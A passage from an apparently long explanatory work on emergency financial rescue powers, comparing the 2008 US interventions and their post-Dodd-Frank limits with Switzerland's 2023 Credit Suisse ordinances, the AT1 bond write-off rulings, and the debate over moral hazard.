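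The steepest fall came after Congress acted. In the week after October 3 the index lost 18 per cent, more than twice its loss on the day of the House defeat. It rose 11.6 per cent on October 13, as governments in Europe and America were announcing or preparing capital and guarantees. Too much happened at once to separate the causes, but the sequence suggests that investors cared more about how the money would be used than about whether Congress had approved it. A standing power limited to buying mortgages would have been available sooner but might not have helped much.

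People who favour standing authority often argue that Congress acts only once the damage is visible. The House's reversal within four days seems to support them, but the bill had also changed by then, so it is impossible to tell from the votes whether the market fall or the new provisions persuaded members. The July law on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is a partial counterexample. Congress passed it more than a month before the government took the companies over, though after their share prices had collapsed. In March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, which included money for emergency lending. It acted within weeks of the pandemic's arrival, but again after markets had plunged.

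The record is also incomplete, because officials tend not to request powers they expect to be refused. The Treasury did not disclose its April plan partly for this reason, and Frank urged the same caution in July. Nobody knows how Congress would have responded to a request in the spring of 2008.

Section 13(3) itself developed in response to earlier damage, from the Depression to the attacks of 2001. So the claim is broadly right, but the damage that prompts a legislature to act may come from the previous crisis, which gives drafters an opportunity in the years after a panic.

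### Switzerland's four days in March 2023

Credit Suisse was Switzerland's second-largest bank. On March 15, 2023, as its share price fell and customers withdrew money, the Swiss National Bank and the financial regulator, FINMA, announced that Credit Suisse still met its capital and liquidity requirements. The National Bank promised to lend if necessary. The next day Credit Suisse asked for help and obtained one facility of about CHF 38 billion and another of CHF 10 billion, according to a Federal Administrative Court judgment (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025).

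Those loans came under the National Bank's existing powers and required collateral, and Credit Suisse had too little ready. On the same day, March 16, the seven-member Federal Council, which is Switzerland's government, issued an emergency ordinance allowing more loans. It relied on two articles of the constitution, neither of which mentions banks. According to Année Politique Suisse, a chronicle of Swiss politics, one lets the government issue ordinances to safeguard the country's interests, and the other lets it do so to counter serious disturbances of public order or security that have occurred or are imminent.

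The Swiss finance ministry (EFD) describes two new layers of lending, each of up to CHF 100 billion:

- The National Bank could lend to Credit Suisse and UBS, the country's largest bank, with only a bankruptcy privilege as protection. This meant that if the borrower failed, the National Bank would be repaid ahead of most other creditors.
- It could lend a further sum with the same privilege and a federal guarantee, so that taxpayers would cover any remaining loss. This layer is called the public liquidity backstop.

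The Swiss government had announced in March 2022 that it wanted to legislate for the backstop, but it had not yet sent parliament a bill when the run began. It therefore had to enact by decree a measure it had designed as standing authority.

The loans did not save the bank. On Sunday, March 19, the authorities announced that UBS would take over Credit Suisse, and the Federal Council amended its ordinance to make the deal possible. The amendment let the merger proceed without the usual shareholder votes. It also guaranteed UBS against up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain Credit Suisse assets, according to an earlier judgment of the same court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025). UBS gave up both the guarantee and the backstop in August 2023, and neither cost the state anything.

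### Parliament votes after the money is committed

The Swiss government can create a power by ordinance, but it still needs parliament's approval to spend. In urgent cases the Finance Delegation, a committee of six members from both chambers, can give that approval. *Anwendung von Notrecht* (2024), the Federal Council's report on the use of emergency law, describes combining ordinances with urgent credits as the council's practice in the crises of the past two decades. For Credit Suisse, the delegation approved CHF 109 billion to cover the federal guarantee on the backstop and the guarantee to UBS.

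The full parliament met in a special session in April. The upper house approved the credits, but the lower house rejected them twice. The rejection had no legal effect because the delegation's approval had already committed the state. In the same session, the lower house requested a report on the limits of emergency law, including whether the two constitutional articles were a sufficient basis for the government's actions.

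A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024. The Federal Council's reply welcomes the inquiry's favourable view of how the authorities handled the crisis, but this is the government's summary of a report on its own conduct.

### The write-off of CHF 16.5 billion of bonds

The most disputed part of the rescue was an order to cancel debt. Credit Suisse had issued Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which pay interest like other bonds but count towards a bank's capital because the bank can write them off under conditions set in the contract. If $5 million of the imaginary bank's $92 million of debts were AT1 bonds, cancelling them would raise its equity from $8 million to $13 million without anyone paying in new money.

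On March 19 the Federal Council added Article 5a to its ordinance, authorising FINMA to order such a write-off. FINMA did so the same day, and Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds, with a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion, became worthless. Shareholders, who come last in an ordinary bankruptcy, received UBS shares worth about CHF 3 billion.

About 3,000 bondholders brought some 360 cases. In its first decision, on October 1, 2025, the Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order. The court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) sets out its reasoning in two steps.

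The court first examined the contract. The bonds allowed a write-off after a "viability event", and FINMA and UBS argued that the state's support for the bank was one. The court disagreed because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, as the authorities had announced four days earlier, and because the emergency loans provided liquidity without directly affecting its equity. The distinction between lending and capital, which had limited what American officials could do in 2008, helped investors in this case.

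The court then asked whether any law allowed the write-off regardless of the contract. Because the order seriously interfered with property, it needed a clear basis in formal legislation. The court found the provisions of the banking and supervision acts too vague. It held Article 5a unconstitutional because the article did not meet the conditions for emergency ordinances, improperly delegated a power to expropriate, and violated the guarantee of ownership.

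The court did not decide whether the bonds must be restored, and it suspended the other cases until its decision on the order becomes final. FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. The appeal was still pending on October 22, 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). Bondholders also sued Switzerland in the United States. Corriere del Ticino's *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026) reported that a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case in July 2026 because Switzerland had acted as a regulator and not as a commercial party. That decision concerned whether Americans could sue Switzerland in American courts, and it leaves the Swiss constitutional question open.

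### What the Supreme Court has already accepted

Two other rulings suggest that the government may do better on appeal. One concerned a shareholder who had invested CHF 149,900 in Credit Suisse and saw his 12,000 shares become 533 UBS shares. He sued the state for CHF 140,783, arguing that the emergency ordinance was unlawful and had caused his loss. The Supreme Court dismissed the claim six days after the bond ruling, according to its press release *Klage gegen Eidgenossenschaft abgewiesen* (2025). It published its written reasons only in September 2026. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026) reports that the judges considered the conditions for using emergency law fulfilled, but describes the judgment as leaving some questions open.

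The other ruling, from October 2026, concerned the finance ministry's decision to cancel or cut bonuses for the top three levels of Credit Suisse's management. The Federal Administrative Court thought the government could only suspend the payments for the duration of the rescue. The Supreme Court overruled it and held the cuts lawful, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026). Bilanz adds that the judges criticised the lower court for reading the law too narrowly and ignoring the legislature's intent.

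The bonus ruling helps FINMA less than it seems to. The cuts rested on Article 10a of the Banking Act, which parliament had enacted years earlier for cases in which a large bank needs state support, so the judges could consider what parliament intended. No comparable provision supported the bond write-off. The shareholder ruling is more relevant because it concerned the emergency ordinance itself, but it dealt with a claim for damages after a merger, not an order cancelling someone's property.

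### Speed, consent and durability compared

The Swiss route was faster. The government changed the law twice in the four days between the public assurance about Credit Suisse and the bank's sale. Congress has sometimes moved quickly, but a two-chamber legislature cannot be relied on to pass a contested bill between a Thursday and a Sunday. Standing authority and decree are therefore the realistic choices when a single bank will not survive until Monday.

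Despite its defects, the American route was better at obtaining legislative consent. Both chambers voted before the Treasury spent anything, and they changed the terms. In Switzerland, six members of parliament approved CHF 109 billion, and the chamber that later objected could not alter the result. The Swiss government also did not have to bargain with anyone who could refuse it, which may be why Article 5a reached the courts with its weaknesses. A hostile parliamentary committee might have asked about expropriation before the judges did.

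The courts have also left the American grant of power in place. Pension funds in Indiana challenged the use of TARP money for Chrysler in 2009, but no court set the spending aside. This is partly because TARP mostly gave money to firms that wanted it, and people seldom sue over that. No court has struck down the Swiss loans and guarantees either. Legal trouble arose where the state took something away from bondholders, who could each point to a loss. A decree that authorizes lending is therefore much safer in court than one that authorizes expropriation, and a drafter who wants officials to have the power to impose losses on creditors should put it in a statute before any crisis. Investors could then also demand a higher return for the risk when they buy the bonds.

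Neither country got lasting authority from its emergency measures. TARP lapsed. Under Swiss law, an emergency ordinance expires after six months unless the government has sent parliament a bill to replace it, and the Federal Council sent one for a permanent backstop in September 2023. Sending the bill is enough to meet the deadline, but parliament doesn't have to decide on it. There had been no time to argue about who should pay in March 2023, but in October 2026, more than three and a half years after the run, the bill was still before the upper house, whose economic committee wanted UBS alone to pay a fee in advance for the protection. finews.ch's *WAK des Ständerats* (2026) reports that the Swiss Bankers Association rejects any such fee.

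## What Congress removed after 2008 and what it put in its place

Unlike TARP, the older powers that officials had stretched in 2008 had no expiry date, so Congress had to pass new laws to remove or narrow them. This clawback began in October 2008, but most of it came in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 21, 2010. The act limited what the Fed and the FDIC could do to keep firms from failing and gave the FDIC a new procedure for closing them.

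### The ban on guaranteeing money market funds

Section 131 of the 2008 rescue act, the law that created TARP, barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund for "any future guaranty programs" for the money market fund industry. The ban is often credited to Dodd-Frank, but Congress passed it on October 3, 2008, during the panic and two weeks after the Treasury announced its guarantee of money market funds. The section, codified in the U.S. Code as *Exchange Stabilization Fund reimbursement*, let the existing guarantee continue and required the Treasury to repay the fund out of the rescue money for anything the guarantee cost.

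Congress suspended the ban from March 27 to December 31, 2020, and it then came back into force. PolicyRisk, a website that reproduces federal law, still listed the ban in 2026.

The ban covers only one source of money, one industry and one kind of help. The Treasury can still use the fund to absorb losses on Fed lending. According to the Congressional Research Service, in March 2020 it pledged $10 billion from the fund to each of several Fed programmes, including one for financial institutions that bought assets from money market funds.

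Section 131 also left unchanged the phrase in the Gold Reserve Act that the Treasury's lawyers had relied on, "other instruments of credit and securities", so the Treasury could still make the same argument for other industries. The ban does not mention issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to be worth exactly $1, although they make much the same promise as a money market fund. *Warsh doesn't want more bailouts, but won't commit to no bailouts* (Williams, 2026) reported that Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, voiced concern in July 2026 about the risks of stablecoins.

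### Section 13(3) after Dodd-Frank

Until 2010, section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let the Fed lend in an emergency to "any individual, partnership, or corporation". Under the current text, the borrower must be a participant in a "program or facility with broad-based eligibility". A programme does not qualify if it removes assets from the balance sheet of "a single and specific company", as the Bear Stearns deal did, or exists to help one company avoid bankruptcy, as the AIG credit line did. The new wording also rules out rescues like those of Citigroup and Bank of America. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Fed used section 13(3) to promise both banks cover for losses on certain assets, though it never paid out on either promise.

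The Fed may no longer lend to insolvent borrowers, but the statute defines insolvency narrowly, as being in bankruptcy or a similar legal proceeding. The imaginary bank whose loans are worth 85 cents on the dollar owes $5.5 million more than it owns, yet it doesn't count as insolvent under this definition until someone starts proceedings against it.

The Fed now also needs the Treasury secretary's approval before it opens any emergency lending programme. Because the president can dismiss the secretary, the elected government can veto these programmes, but it still cannot order the Fed to lend.

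Congress kept the old requirement that loans be "secured to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank and added that the collateral must be enough to protect taxpayers from losses. The Reserve Bank must assign all collateral a "lendable value", the amount it will lend against that collateral. If it values a bond at $100 and applies a discount of 20 per cent, it can lend $80. The new wording changed practice little, because the Fed's lawyers already believed that loans required a reasonable expectation of full repayment.

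Within seven days of authorising help, the Fed must tell two congressional committees who received it, how much, on what terms, why, and what it expects the help to cost taxpayers. It must then send updates every 30 days. The 2008 rescue act had already required a report within seven days, but required updates only every 60 days.

The rest of the old clause survives, including the undefined phrase "unusual and exigent" and the emergency voting rule, and the law still sets no limit on the amount.

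### Why the Fed tightened its own rule

Dodd-Frank required the Fed to write detailed rules for its emergency lending. The Fed published a draft in December 2013 that largely repeated the statute. It received fewer than a dozen comments. Most commenters asked for changes, and critics complained that the draft left the important terms vague. The Board approved a stricter version on November 30, 2015.

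According to the Federal Reserve's (2015) notice of the final rule, commenters worried that if the law prohibited a programme for "a single and specific company", the Fed might put two failing companies into one programme and call it broad-based. The final rule therefore excludes any programme designed to save "one or more" specific companies. It also requires at least five firms to be eligible, a number that matches one in a legislative proposal of the time. A programme whose purpose is to rescue specific firms is prohibited even if five or more are eligible. The notice specifically rules out a joint programme for Bear Stearns and AIG.

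Commenters also thought the statutory definition of insolvency was too weak. Under the rule, a firm is insolvent if it has generally not been paying its undisputed debts during the previous 90 days. This test identifies firms in slow decline better than firms facing a run. Bear Stearns was still paying its lenders days before it ran out of cash, so it would probably have counted as solvent.

The Fed or a Reserve Bank may also judge a firm insolvent from its accounts or other information. Only this part of the rule can cover a firm that pays its bills but owes more than it owns. When time is short, however, the Reserve Bank may rely on a certificate from the borrower's chief executive, which covers legal proceedings and unpaid debts but not the value of the firm's assets. If the certificate contains a knowing and material falsehood, the whole loan falls due at once and the Fed must refer the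 case to law enforcement. A solvent firm also may not borrow in order to pass the money to an insolvent one.

The rule requires the Fed to charge a penalty rate, meaning a rate higher than borrowers would pay in normal times. Suppose companies usually borrow at 3 per cent and the market demands 9 per cent in a panic. The Fed could lend at 5 per cent, which would help companies during the panic but give them a reason to borrow elsewhere once markets recover. The Fed said it had followed this practice in 2008, and it declined to set a figure in advance.

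Each programme must stop making new loans after one year unless five Board members and the Treasury secretary agree to renew it. Each renewal can last up to a year, and the rule does not limit the number of renewals. The Board must review each programme at least every six months.

The Fed rejected one commenter's request that it seek a joint resolution of Congress before lending. It replied that Congress had required this for certain FDIC guarantees but not for lending under section 13(3), and that Congress alone decides when to act. The Fed also declined to restrict the types of collateral it would accept.

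The five-firm minimum, the 90-day test, the explicit penalty rate and the one-year limit are in the Fed's rule, not the statute, so the Board could change them without Congress. It would normally have to publish a proposal and invite comments, but American agencies can sometimes skip that step in an emergency. Only Congress can remove the bar on helping a single company, because that is in the statute.

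### Protecting a failed bank's creditors and guaranteeing all banks

In 2008 the FDIC used the systemic risk exception to do two things that accounts of Dodd-Frank often confuse. It agreed to protect the creditors of a particular bank, Wachovia, and it guaranteed the new debt of banks in general. Congress later narrowed the power to protect a particular bank's creditors and required its own approval for general guarantees.

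The exception now applies only to a bank for which the FDIC "has been appointed receiver", according to the U.S. Code. A receiver takes over a failed firm and settles its affairs. The FDIC may give the extra help only to wind the bank up. The voting rules and the special charge on banks have not changed. Officials can still protect every depositor at a failed bank, as they did in March 2023, but they could not repeat the Wachovia decision in the same form because Wachovia was still open.

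The U.S. Code's *Federal Reserve System Provisions* (2023) require a separate procedure for a general guarantee of bank debt. At the Treasury secretary's request, two-thirds of each board must find a "liquidity event", meaning that firms in general cannot sell assets or borrow against them on anything like the usual terms, or that unsecured credit has become unusually hard to get. The secretary must consent in writing and, after consulting the president, set a maximum amount. The president then sends the plan to Congress, and the FDIC cannot issue guarantees until Congress approves the plan by joint resolution.

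Another clause forbids the FDIC from using the systemic risk exception, as it did in 2008, for any "widely available debt guarantee program". In effect, Congress sided with critics of the 2008 guarantee such as Richard Carnell. The requirement for a vote was still law in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Emergency Financial Stabilization* (2026).

Congress tried to make its own vote quick. If the Senate is away, it must return by the second day after the request arrives. Senators may move to take up the resolution from the fourth to the seventh day after the request, debate lasts at most ten hours, and nobody may offer amendments. Officials took about ten days to get the FDIC's October 2008 programme from first discussion to announcement, so a week for Congress might be workable, but it is far too slow for a bank losing deposits by the hour.

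The procedure also sets no timetable for the House of Representatives, which rejected the rescue bill in September 2008. Because the resolution is a single sentence of fixed wording, members can only accept or refuse the plan. They could not add oversight or pay limits, as they did to TARP, or attach tax breaks to win votes.

The guarantee has stricter financial terms than its predecessor. Only solvent banks, their parent companies and affiliates may take part. "Solvent" here means having assets that exceed debts, which is a harder test to meet than the one in section 13(3). Participants must cover all losses through fees and, if necessary, a special charge, and the FDIC may not borrow from its deposit insurance fund. The FDIC must take over any bank that defaults on guaranteed debt.

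Dodd-Frank originally provided that a guarantee of deposits in accounts that pay no interest, such as payroll accounts, "shall not" be treated as a debt guarantee, so this procedure could not cover them. In March 2020 Congress changed "shall not" to "may" and set no end date for the change. With a vote of Congress, the FDIC could therefore now guarantee both debt and these deposits, as it did in 2008.

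### Closing a firm that is not a bank

Fed officials argued that they had rescued firms such as AIG in 2008 because the only alternative was an ordinary bankruptcy, and they asked Congress for a procedure like the one the FDIC uses for banks. Title II of Dodd-Frank created one, called orderly liquidation authority.

The main argument for ending loans to single firms was that the new procedure made them unnecessary. Janet Yellen, who chaired the Fed when it adopted the 2015 rule, said in her *Opening Statement on the draft final rule* that Congress enacted orderly resolution "in place of" those loans. Ben Bernanke, who had made the loans, agreed. The Congressional Research Service quotes him as writing in 2015 that the power to make them "was no longer needed and, appropriately, was eliminated".

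The procedure has six steps:

1. **Recommendation.** Two-thirds of the Fed's Board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board recommend it in writing. If the firm's largest American business is a securities broker, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes instead of the FDIC. If it is an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office, part of the Treasury, must agree instead.
2. **Finding.** The Treasury secretary consults the president and finds, among other things, that the firm is in default or in danger of it, that no private buyer or lender can prevent this, and that an ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability. The law firm Freshfields describes the procedure as a back-up to bankruptcy for this reason.
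3. **Court.** If the firm's directors object, the secretary petitions a federal court in Washington in secret. The court has 24 hours and may consider only whether the secretary acted arbitrarily in finding that the company is a financial firm and is in default or danger of default. If the court does not rule in time, the secretary wins automatically.
4. **Takeover.** The FDIC becomes receiver and removes the managers responsible for the failure. It can move the sound parts of the business to a temporary company, called a bridge company, while it sells or closes the rest. It normally has three years, with up to two extensions of a year each.
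5. **Money.** The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury. In the first 30 days, the limit is 10 per cent of the firm's total assets. After that it is 90 per cent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment.
6. **Losses.** Shareholders lose their money first and unsecured creditors next. If the FDIC still cannot repay the Treasury, it must recover the money from creditors who received more than they would have in a liquidation, and then from a charge on large financial firms. The law forbids any final loss to taxpayers.

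The procedure covers the parent companies of ordinary banks but not the banks themselves, which the FDIC already had the power to close. Debevoise's *FDIC Report Expresses Confidence in GSIB Resolution* (2024) discusses the FDIC's April 2024 report on how it would close the largest American banking groups. The FDIC prefers to take over only the parent company, so that the bank and the other subsidiaries stay open.

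Suppose a parent company owns the imaginary bank, and the group's $92 million of debt consists of $77 million in deposits and $15 million in long-term bonds that the parent issued. If the loans are worth 85 cents on the dollar, the group has lost $13.5 million.

The loss wipes out the $8 million of equity and takes $5.5 million from the bondholders. The FDIC then exchanges their bonds for shares in a new parent company. The new group has assets of $86.5 million, deposits of $77 million and equity of $9.5 million. It is solvent again without government capital, although the bank may need loans until its depositors calm down. The method fails if the loans are worth less than about 74 cents on the dollar, because the loss then exceeds the equity and bonds combined.

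The procedure would have allowed AIG's parent company to fail while its insurance businesses kept operating, which New York Fed staff had ruled out in 2008. State regulators would have remained in charge of the insurers. Funding might have been tight, because AIG's roughly $1 trillion of assets would have let the FDIC borrow about $100 billion in the first month, whereas the Fed committed almost $123 billion to AIG in a similar period. But AIG might have needed less in receivership, because a firm in receivership can stop paying some of its creditors.

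Creditors' legal position is also clearer than it was for holders of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds. American investors who buy a parent company's bonds can learn from a statute, years in advance, that the FDIC may impose losses on them. But the court can consider very little before the takeover, and no creditor has yet had occasion to test whether this limited review adequately protects their property.

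Nobody has used the procedure. In April 2024 Martin Gruenberg, then chair of the FDIC, said the agency had "yet to execute an orderly resolution" of one of the largest American banking groups, and that there would be questions about whether it could until it had done so (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). No use has become public since. The lack of use is weak evidence about whether the procedure works, because the American failures of 2023 began at banks that the FDIC could close under its older powers. But Congress did give up a tool that had worked, at least in the sense that the Fed got its money back, for one that exists only in statutes and plans. In June 2026 the FDIC also proposed to ease some of the preparation by reducing the planning requirements for big banks, according to *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees* (Sanneh, 2026).

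### Six actions of 2008 under the law of 2026

| Action in 2008 | Status in 2026 | Reason | Possible without a new vote of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns loan | Barred without Congress | Section 13(3) excludes programmes for a single company | Orderly liquidation |
| AIG credit line | Barred without Congress | The same | Orderly liquidation of the parent company |
| Commercial paper lending | Allowed with conditions | Broad-based, but needs Treasury approval, at least five eligible firms, solvent borrowers and a penalty rate | The same programme, on these terms |
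| Money fund guarantee | Barred without Congress | Section 131 of the 2008 rescue act | Fed loans to institutions that buy the funds' assets |
| Bank debt guarantee | Barred without Congress | Dodd-Frank requires a joint resolution | Protection for creditors of a bank already in receivership |
| Capital injection | Barred without Congress | TARP has expired | Turning creditors' claims into shares during an orderly liquidation |

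Officials could not repeat any of the six interventions on their 2008 terms, and five would now need a vote of Congress. Capital injection is the only one of those five that also needed a vote in 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 cut TARP's ceiling from $700 billion to $475 billion and barred new programmes under it. TARP's remaining power to make purchases ended that October.

A small exception remains for banks. The FDIC may still buy some of a bank's securities to keep the bank from failing, if this option costs the insurance fund the least and the bank's managers have been competent and honest. But it may not buy common or voting shares, and it could not use this power to recapitalise nine large banks in a week.

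The entry for Bear Stearns is open to doubt. The Fed's 2015 notice lists the programme for investment banks, which came too late for Bear, among those the Fed could still create. Current law would have let the Fed open such a programme a few days earlier to support the whole market, but not to save Bear. A run on one investment bank usually threatens others, so officials could often honestly argue that they were supporting the market.

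Courts have seldom reviewed decisions of this kind, so the main checks are the Treasury secretary beforehand and Congress afterwards. The law much more clearly rules out a deal made for one firm, such as the purchase of Bear Stearns's mortgage assets, because no general purpose could explain it. AIG would also have been harder to help through a general programme, since few other insurers had made comparable promises on mortgage securities.

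Warsh, a member of the Fed's Board in 2008, criticised past bailouts in July 2026, in his first appearance before Congress as chairman. According to Williams, Warsh did not rule out intervening in future.

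## Whether to keep rescue powers in reserve: the crisis managers' case and the moral hazard case

Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who led the American rescue in 2008, thought Congress had removed too much emergency authority, and between 2016 and 2019 they asked for much of it back. Their opponents argued that rescue powers encourage the risk-taking that makes rescues necessary. Some also thought the Dodd-Frank reform act of 2010 had left open so many routes to a rescue that it had barely changed what bankers could expect.

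### What the crisis managers wanted back

In an October 2016 lecture, Geithner made the case for keeping rescue powers in reserve. The IMF published the lecture in 2017 as *Are We Safer? The Case for Strengthening the Bagehot Arsenal*. In the published version, he judges a country's safety by how fragile its financial firms are, how much room the government has to cut interest rates and borrow, and what emergency powers its officials hold.

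American firms had become sturdier. Debts that creditors could call in at short notice had fallen by about 20 per cent of GDP since 2008, and banks had to hold five to ten times as much capital as before. But interest rates were close to zero, public debt had roughly doubled as a share of GDP, and officials had fewer emergency powers than in 2007. Geithner concluded that the country was less vulnerable to a modest crisis but more vulnerable to an extreme one. The point about interest rates is now out of date, because the Fed raised its main rate above 5 per cent in 2023.

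Geithner thought emergency powers were still necessary even if banks held more capital. American banks held much more capital in the decades before the Great Depression, and the country still had repeated panics. The losses of 2008 are also a poor guide to how much capital banks need, because they would have been larger without the rescue.

| Power Geithner wanted | Reason |
|---|---|
| Lend wherever large amounts of debt can run | The Fed lends routinely only to banks, which are a smaller part of finance in America than in many other countries |
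| Guarantee debts at the core of the system | Secured loans did not stop the run in 2008 |
| Inject capital early | Waiting can leave only nationalisation or collapse |
| Wind up large firms with more discretion over losses | Losses for one firm's creditors can frighten creditors elsewhere |
| Lend dollars to foreign central banks and firms | Many foreign firms have large debts in dollars |

The imaginary bank shows why a guarantee can stop a run when a loan can't. The bank has $10 million in cash, $90 million of sound loans and $92 million of deposits. If the Fed discounts the loans by 20 per cent to protect itself, it will lend at most $72 million. The bank can then pay out $82 million, and the last $10 million of deposits must wait. No depositor wants to be in that last group, so the run may continue even though the bank is solvent. A believable guarantee of all $92 million removes the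 reason to run.

Geithner also objected to the rule that the Fed must tell Congress which firms borrow in an emergency. Banks fear that the news will leak, so they put off borrowing until they are desperate. Evidence from 2008 gives this concern some support. Banks paid almost half a percentage point more to borrow at Fed auctions than the Fed charged for an ordinary loan, apparently because taking an ordinary loan looked like a sign of weakness.

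Geithner's criticism of orderly liquidation authority, the Dodd-Frank procedure for closing large financial firms, was more fundamental. He thought it promising for a single firm brought down by fraud or one bad bet. In a general panic, however, imposing losses on one firm's bondholders gives bondholders at every other weak firm a reason to pull their money out. Geithner wanted officials to be able to guarantee other firms' debts at the same time, a power Congress had taken away.

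In the New York Times article *What We Need to Fight the Next Financial Crisis*, Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson (2018) wrote that Congress had taken away the FDIC's power to guarantee bank debt generally, some of the Fed's freedom to lend in an emergency, and the Treasury's power to guarantee money market funds. In 2019, when they published their book *Firefighting*, their case went beyond restoring these powers. In a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Will we survive the next financial crisis?* (2019), they write that if they had begun the crisis with authority to recapitalise firms, they could have acted "more forcefully, swiftly and comprehensively".

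### America as the outlier

The Group of Thirty, a private body of senior financiers, officials and academics, compared emergency powers in several large economies and interviewed about 30 experts for *Managing the Next Financial Crisis* (2018).

| | United States | Britain | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the central bank lend to non-banks in normal times? | No | Yes, to some | Yes, to some | Yes, to some |
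| Can officials guarantee bank debt generally? | Only if Congress approves | Yes, within state aid rules | Yes, within state aid rules | Yes |
| Is there a standing facility for capital injections? | No | No | Yes, but creditors must normally take losses first | Yes |

The United States was the only one of these that had substantially cut its legal powers after the crisis. The Group of Thirty judged this a good trade for a "modest shock", such as one large bank's failure, and a bad one for a "systemic shock", defined as an event that raises doubts about the solvency of the whole financial sector. The group accepted that a society might reasonably choose weaker defences in a panic in return for less moral hazard in normal times. But it urged people to recognise the choice and recommended that governments and central banks explore ways to strengthen their emergency tools.

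The report also contains evidence that legal powers are not enough. Many central banks with broad authority hesitated to use it when the crisis began. Ireland had the power to guarantee its banks in 2008 and used it, but the guarantee was twice the size of the Irish economy. Investors doubted it, and honouring it helped push the state into a debt crisis. One interviewee thought that even proposing another response like that of 2008 would be "political suicide" in Europe.

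### Defending their own record

Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson had an obvious interest in this argument, because if they lacked the right tools in 2008, some of the damage was the fault of the law rather than of their decisions. The American Prospect complained that their 2018 article spent only a few words on their own failure to foresee the crisis.

The Group of Thirty was not neutral either. Geithner co-chaired the study, and the working group included Thomas Baxter, formerly the New York Fed's chief lawyer. The study's vice-chair, Axel Weber, was chairman of UBS, and some members of the working group held posts at JPMorgan Chase and Santander. Large banks benefit when their creditors expect a government rescue.

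These interests matter less for the group's account of what the law allows, which anyone can check, than for its claim that earlier authority to inject capital would have shortened the crisis. Nobody can check that claim, and in making it the three men are judging their own conduct. They also expressed some optimism. When an interviewer asked in September 2018 whether regulators could handle a repeat of the crisis, Paulson replied that "you're not going to get me to say that we couldn't do it today", according to Reg Report's *Former Fed Treasury leaders voice confidence in regulators ability to address future* (2018). Bernanke had written in 2015 that Congress was right to end Fed loans to single firms, so he did not want every old power back.

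### The bills that would have cut deeper

Some members of Congress thought the clawback had not gone far enough. In May 2015 senators Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the Bailout Prevention Act. Their bill kept emergency lending but required at least five eligible firms, a public certificate that each borrower was solvent, and an interest rate at least five percentage points above the rate on comparable Treasury debt.

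The bill's terms were close to Bagehot's rule, but they specified the penalty rate. Bernanke objected that few firms would borrow on such terms until it was too late. The bill never came to a vote, but the Fed adopted the five-firm minimum later that year and declined to specify a penalty rate.

Jeb Hensarling, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, wanted to go further, arguing that Dodd-Frank had written bailouts into law. With his support, the House passed H.R. 3189 in November 2015, by 241 votes to 185, and H.R. 10 in June 2017, by 233 to 186. Both would have required nine of the twelve regional Reserve Bank presidents, as well as five members of the Fed's Board, to approve emergency lending, so any four presidents could have blocked a programme. H.R. 10 would also have repealed orderly liquidation authority and sent failing firms to a bankruptcy court.

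Fed Chair Janet Yellen wrote to House leaders in November 2015 that the first bill would in effect end the Fed's remaining ability to act in a crisis. She too was defending her own institution, but her position was consistent. She had supported ending loans to single firms because orderly liquidation would replace them. H.R. 10 would have removed orderly liquidation as well, leaving officials with much the same choice they faced over Lehman Brothers and fewer ways to avoid it. The Senate passed neither bill.

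The bills' supporters could answer that this was the purpose. If officials have no alternative to bankruptcy, creditors will expect bankruptcy and lend more carefully. That argument works only if creditors believe Congress would refuse to change the law again in a panic.

### Whether the narrowing had any force

Wilmarth (2011), a law professor, doubted in *The Dodd-Frank Act* that the act would stop rescues, because several routes remained. The Fed could still lend to groups of firms. The Federal Home Loan Banks, which are government-sponsored lenders to banks, could support a troubled financial group. The FDIC could borrow from the Treasury during an orderly liquidation and protect favoured creditors in full, or it could use the systemic risk exception for a failed bank. It used that exception in March 2023.

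Wilmarth therefore focused less on banning rescues than on making them less valuable to large firms. He wanted the largest firms to pay premiums into a rescue fund before any crisis, with riskier firms paying more. Under Dodd-Frank, the surviving firms pay afterwards, so the firm that took the risk may pay nothing. He also proposed strictly separating insured banks from their riskier sister companies.

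Michel (2015), in *Dodd–Frank's Title XI Does Not End Federal Reserve Bailouts*, reached a similar conclusion for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. By his count, the Fed could have run roughly half of its special 2008 programmes under the new law. He also showed that a broad-based facility can lend mostly to a few firms. The Fed's programme for investment banks and other large securities dealers was open to more than 20 firms, but four of them took almost 80 per cent of the money.

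The Group of Thirty noticed a similar loophole. The Fed could open a programme to a whole industry on terms so harsh that only the firm in trouble would apply. The group feared that Congress would respond by cutting the Fed's powers again. It thought the limits on guarantees were much harder to evade than the limits on lending.

So people who disagreed about whether rescues are desirable largely agreed that the lending restrictions had loopholes. Michel concluded that the Fed should have no emergency lending power. He reasoned that private lenders will always lend to a solvent firm with good collateral, so a firm that cannot borrow is probably insolvent. In his view, the Fed should supply cash through regular auctions open to healthy banks, which would then lend it to sound borrowers, and Congress could vote on any further aid.

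His best evidence concerns ordinary Fed loans. Of 530 banks and savings institutions that failed between January 1985 and May 1991, 437 had the worst supervisory rating, and 60 per cent owed the Fed money when they failed. This fits Correia and colleagues' historical finding that failed banks had usually been weak beforehand.

But Michel's reasoning assumes that private lenders stay calm. In a panic, a bank with spare cash may hoard it because it fears a run itself, or because it cannot value the collateral the same day. Borrowers repaid the Fed's 2008 emergency loans with interest, which is evidence against the claim that only insolvent firms needed them. The evidence is not conclusive, because some borrowers might have defaulted if TARP and the guarantees had not rescued the wider system at the same time.

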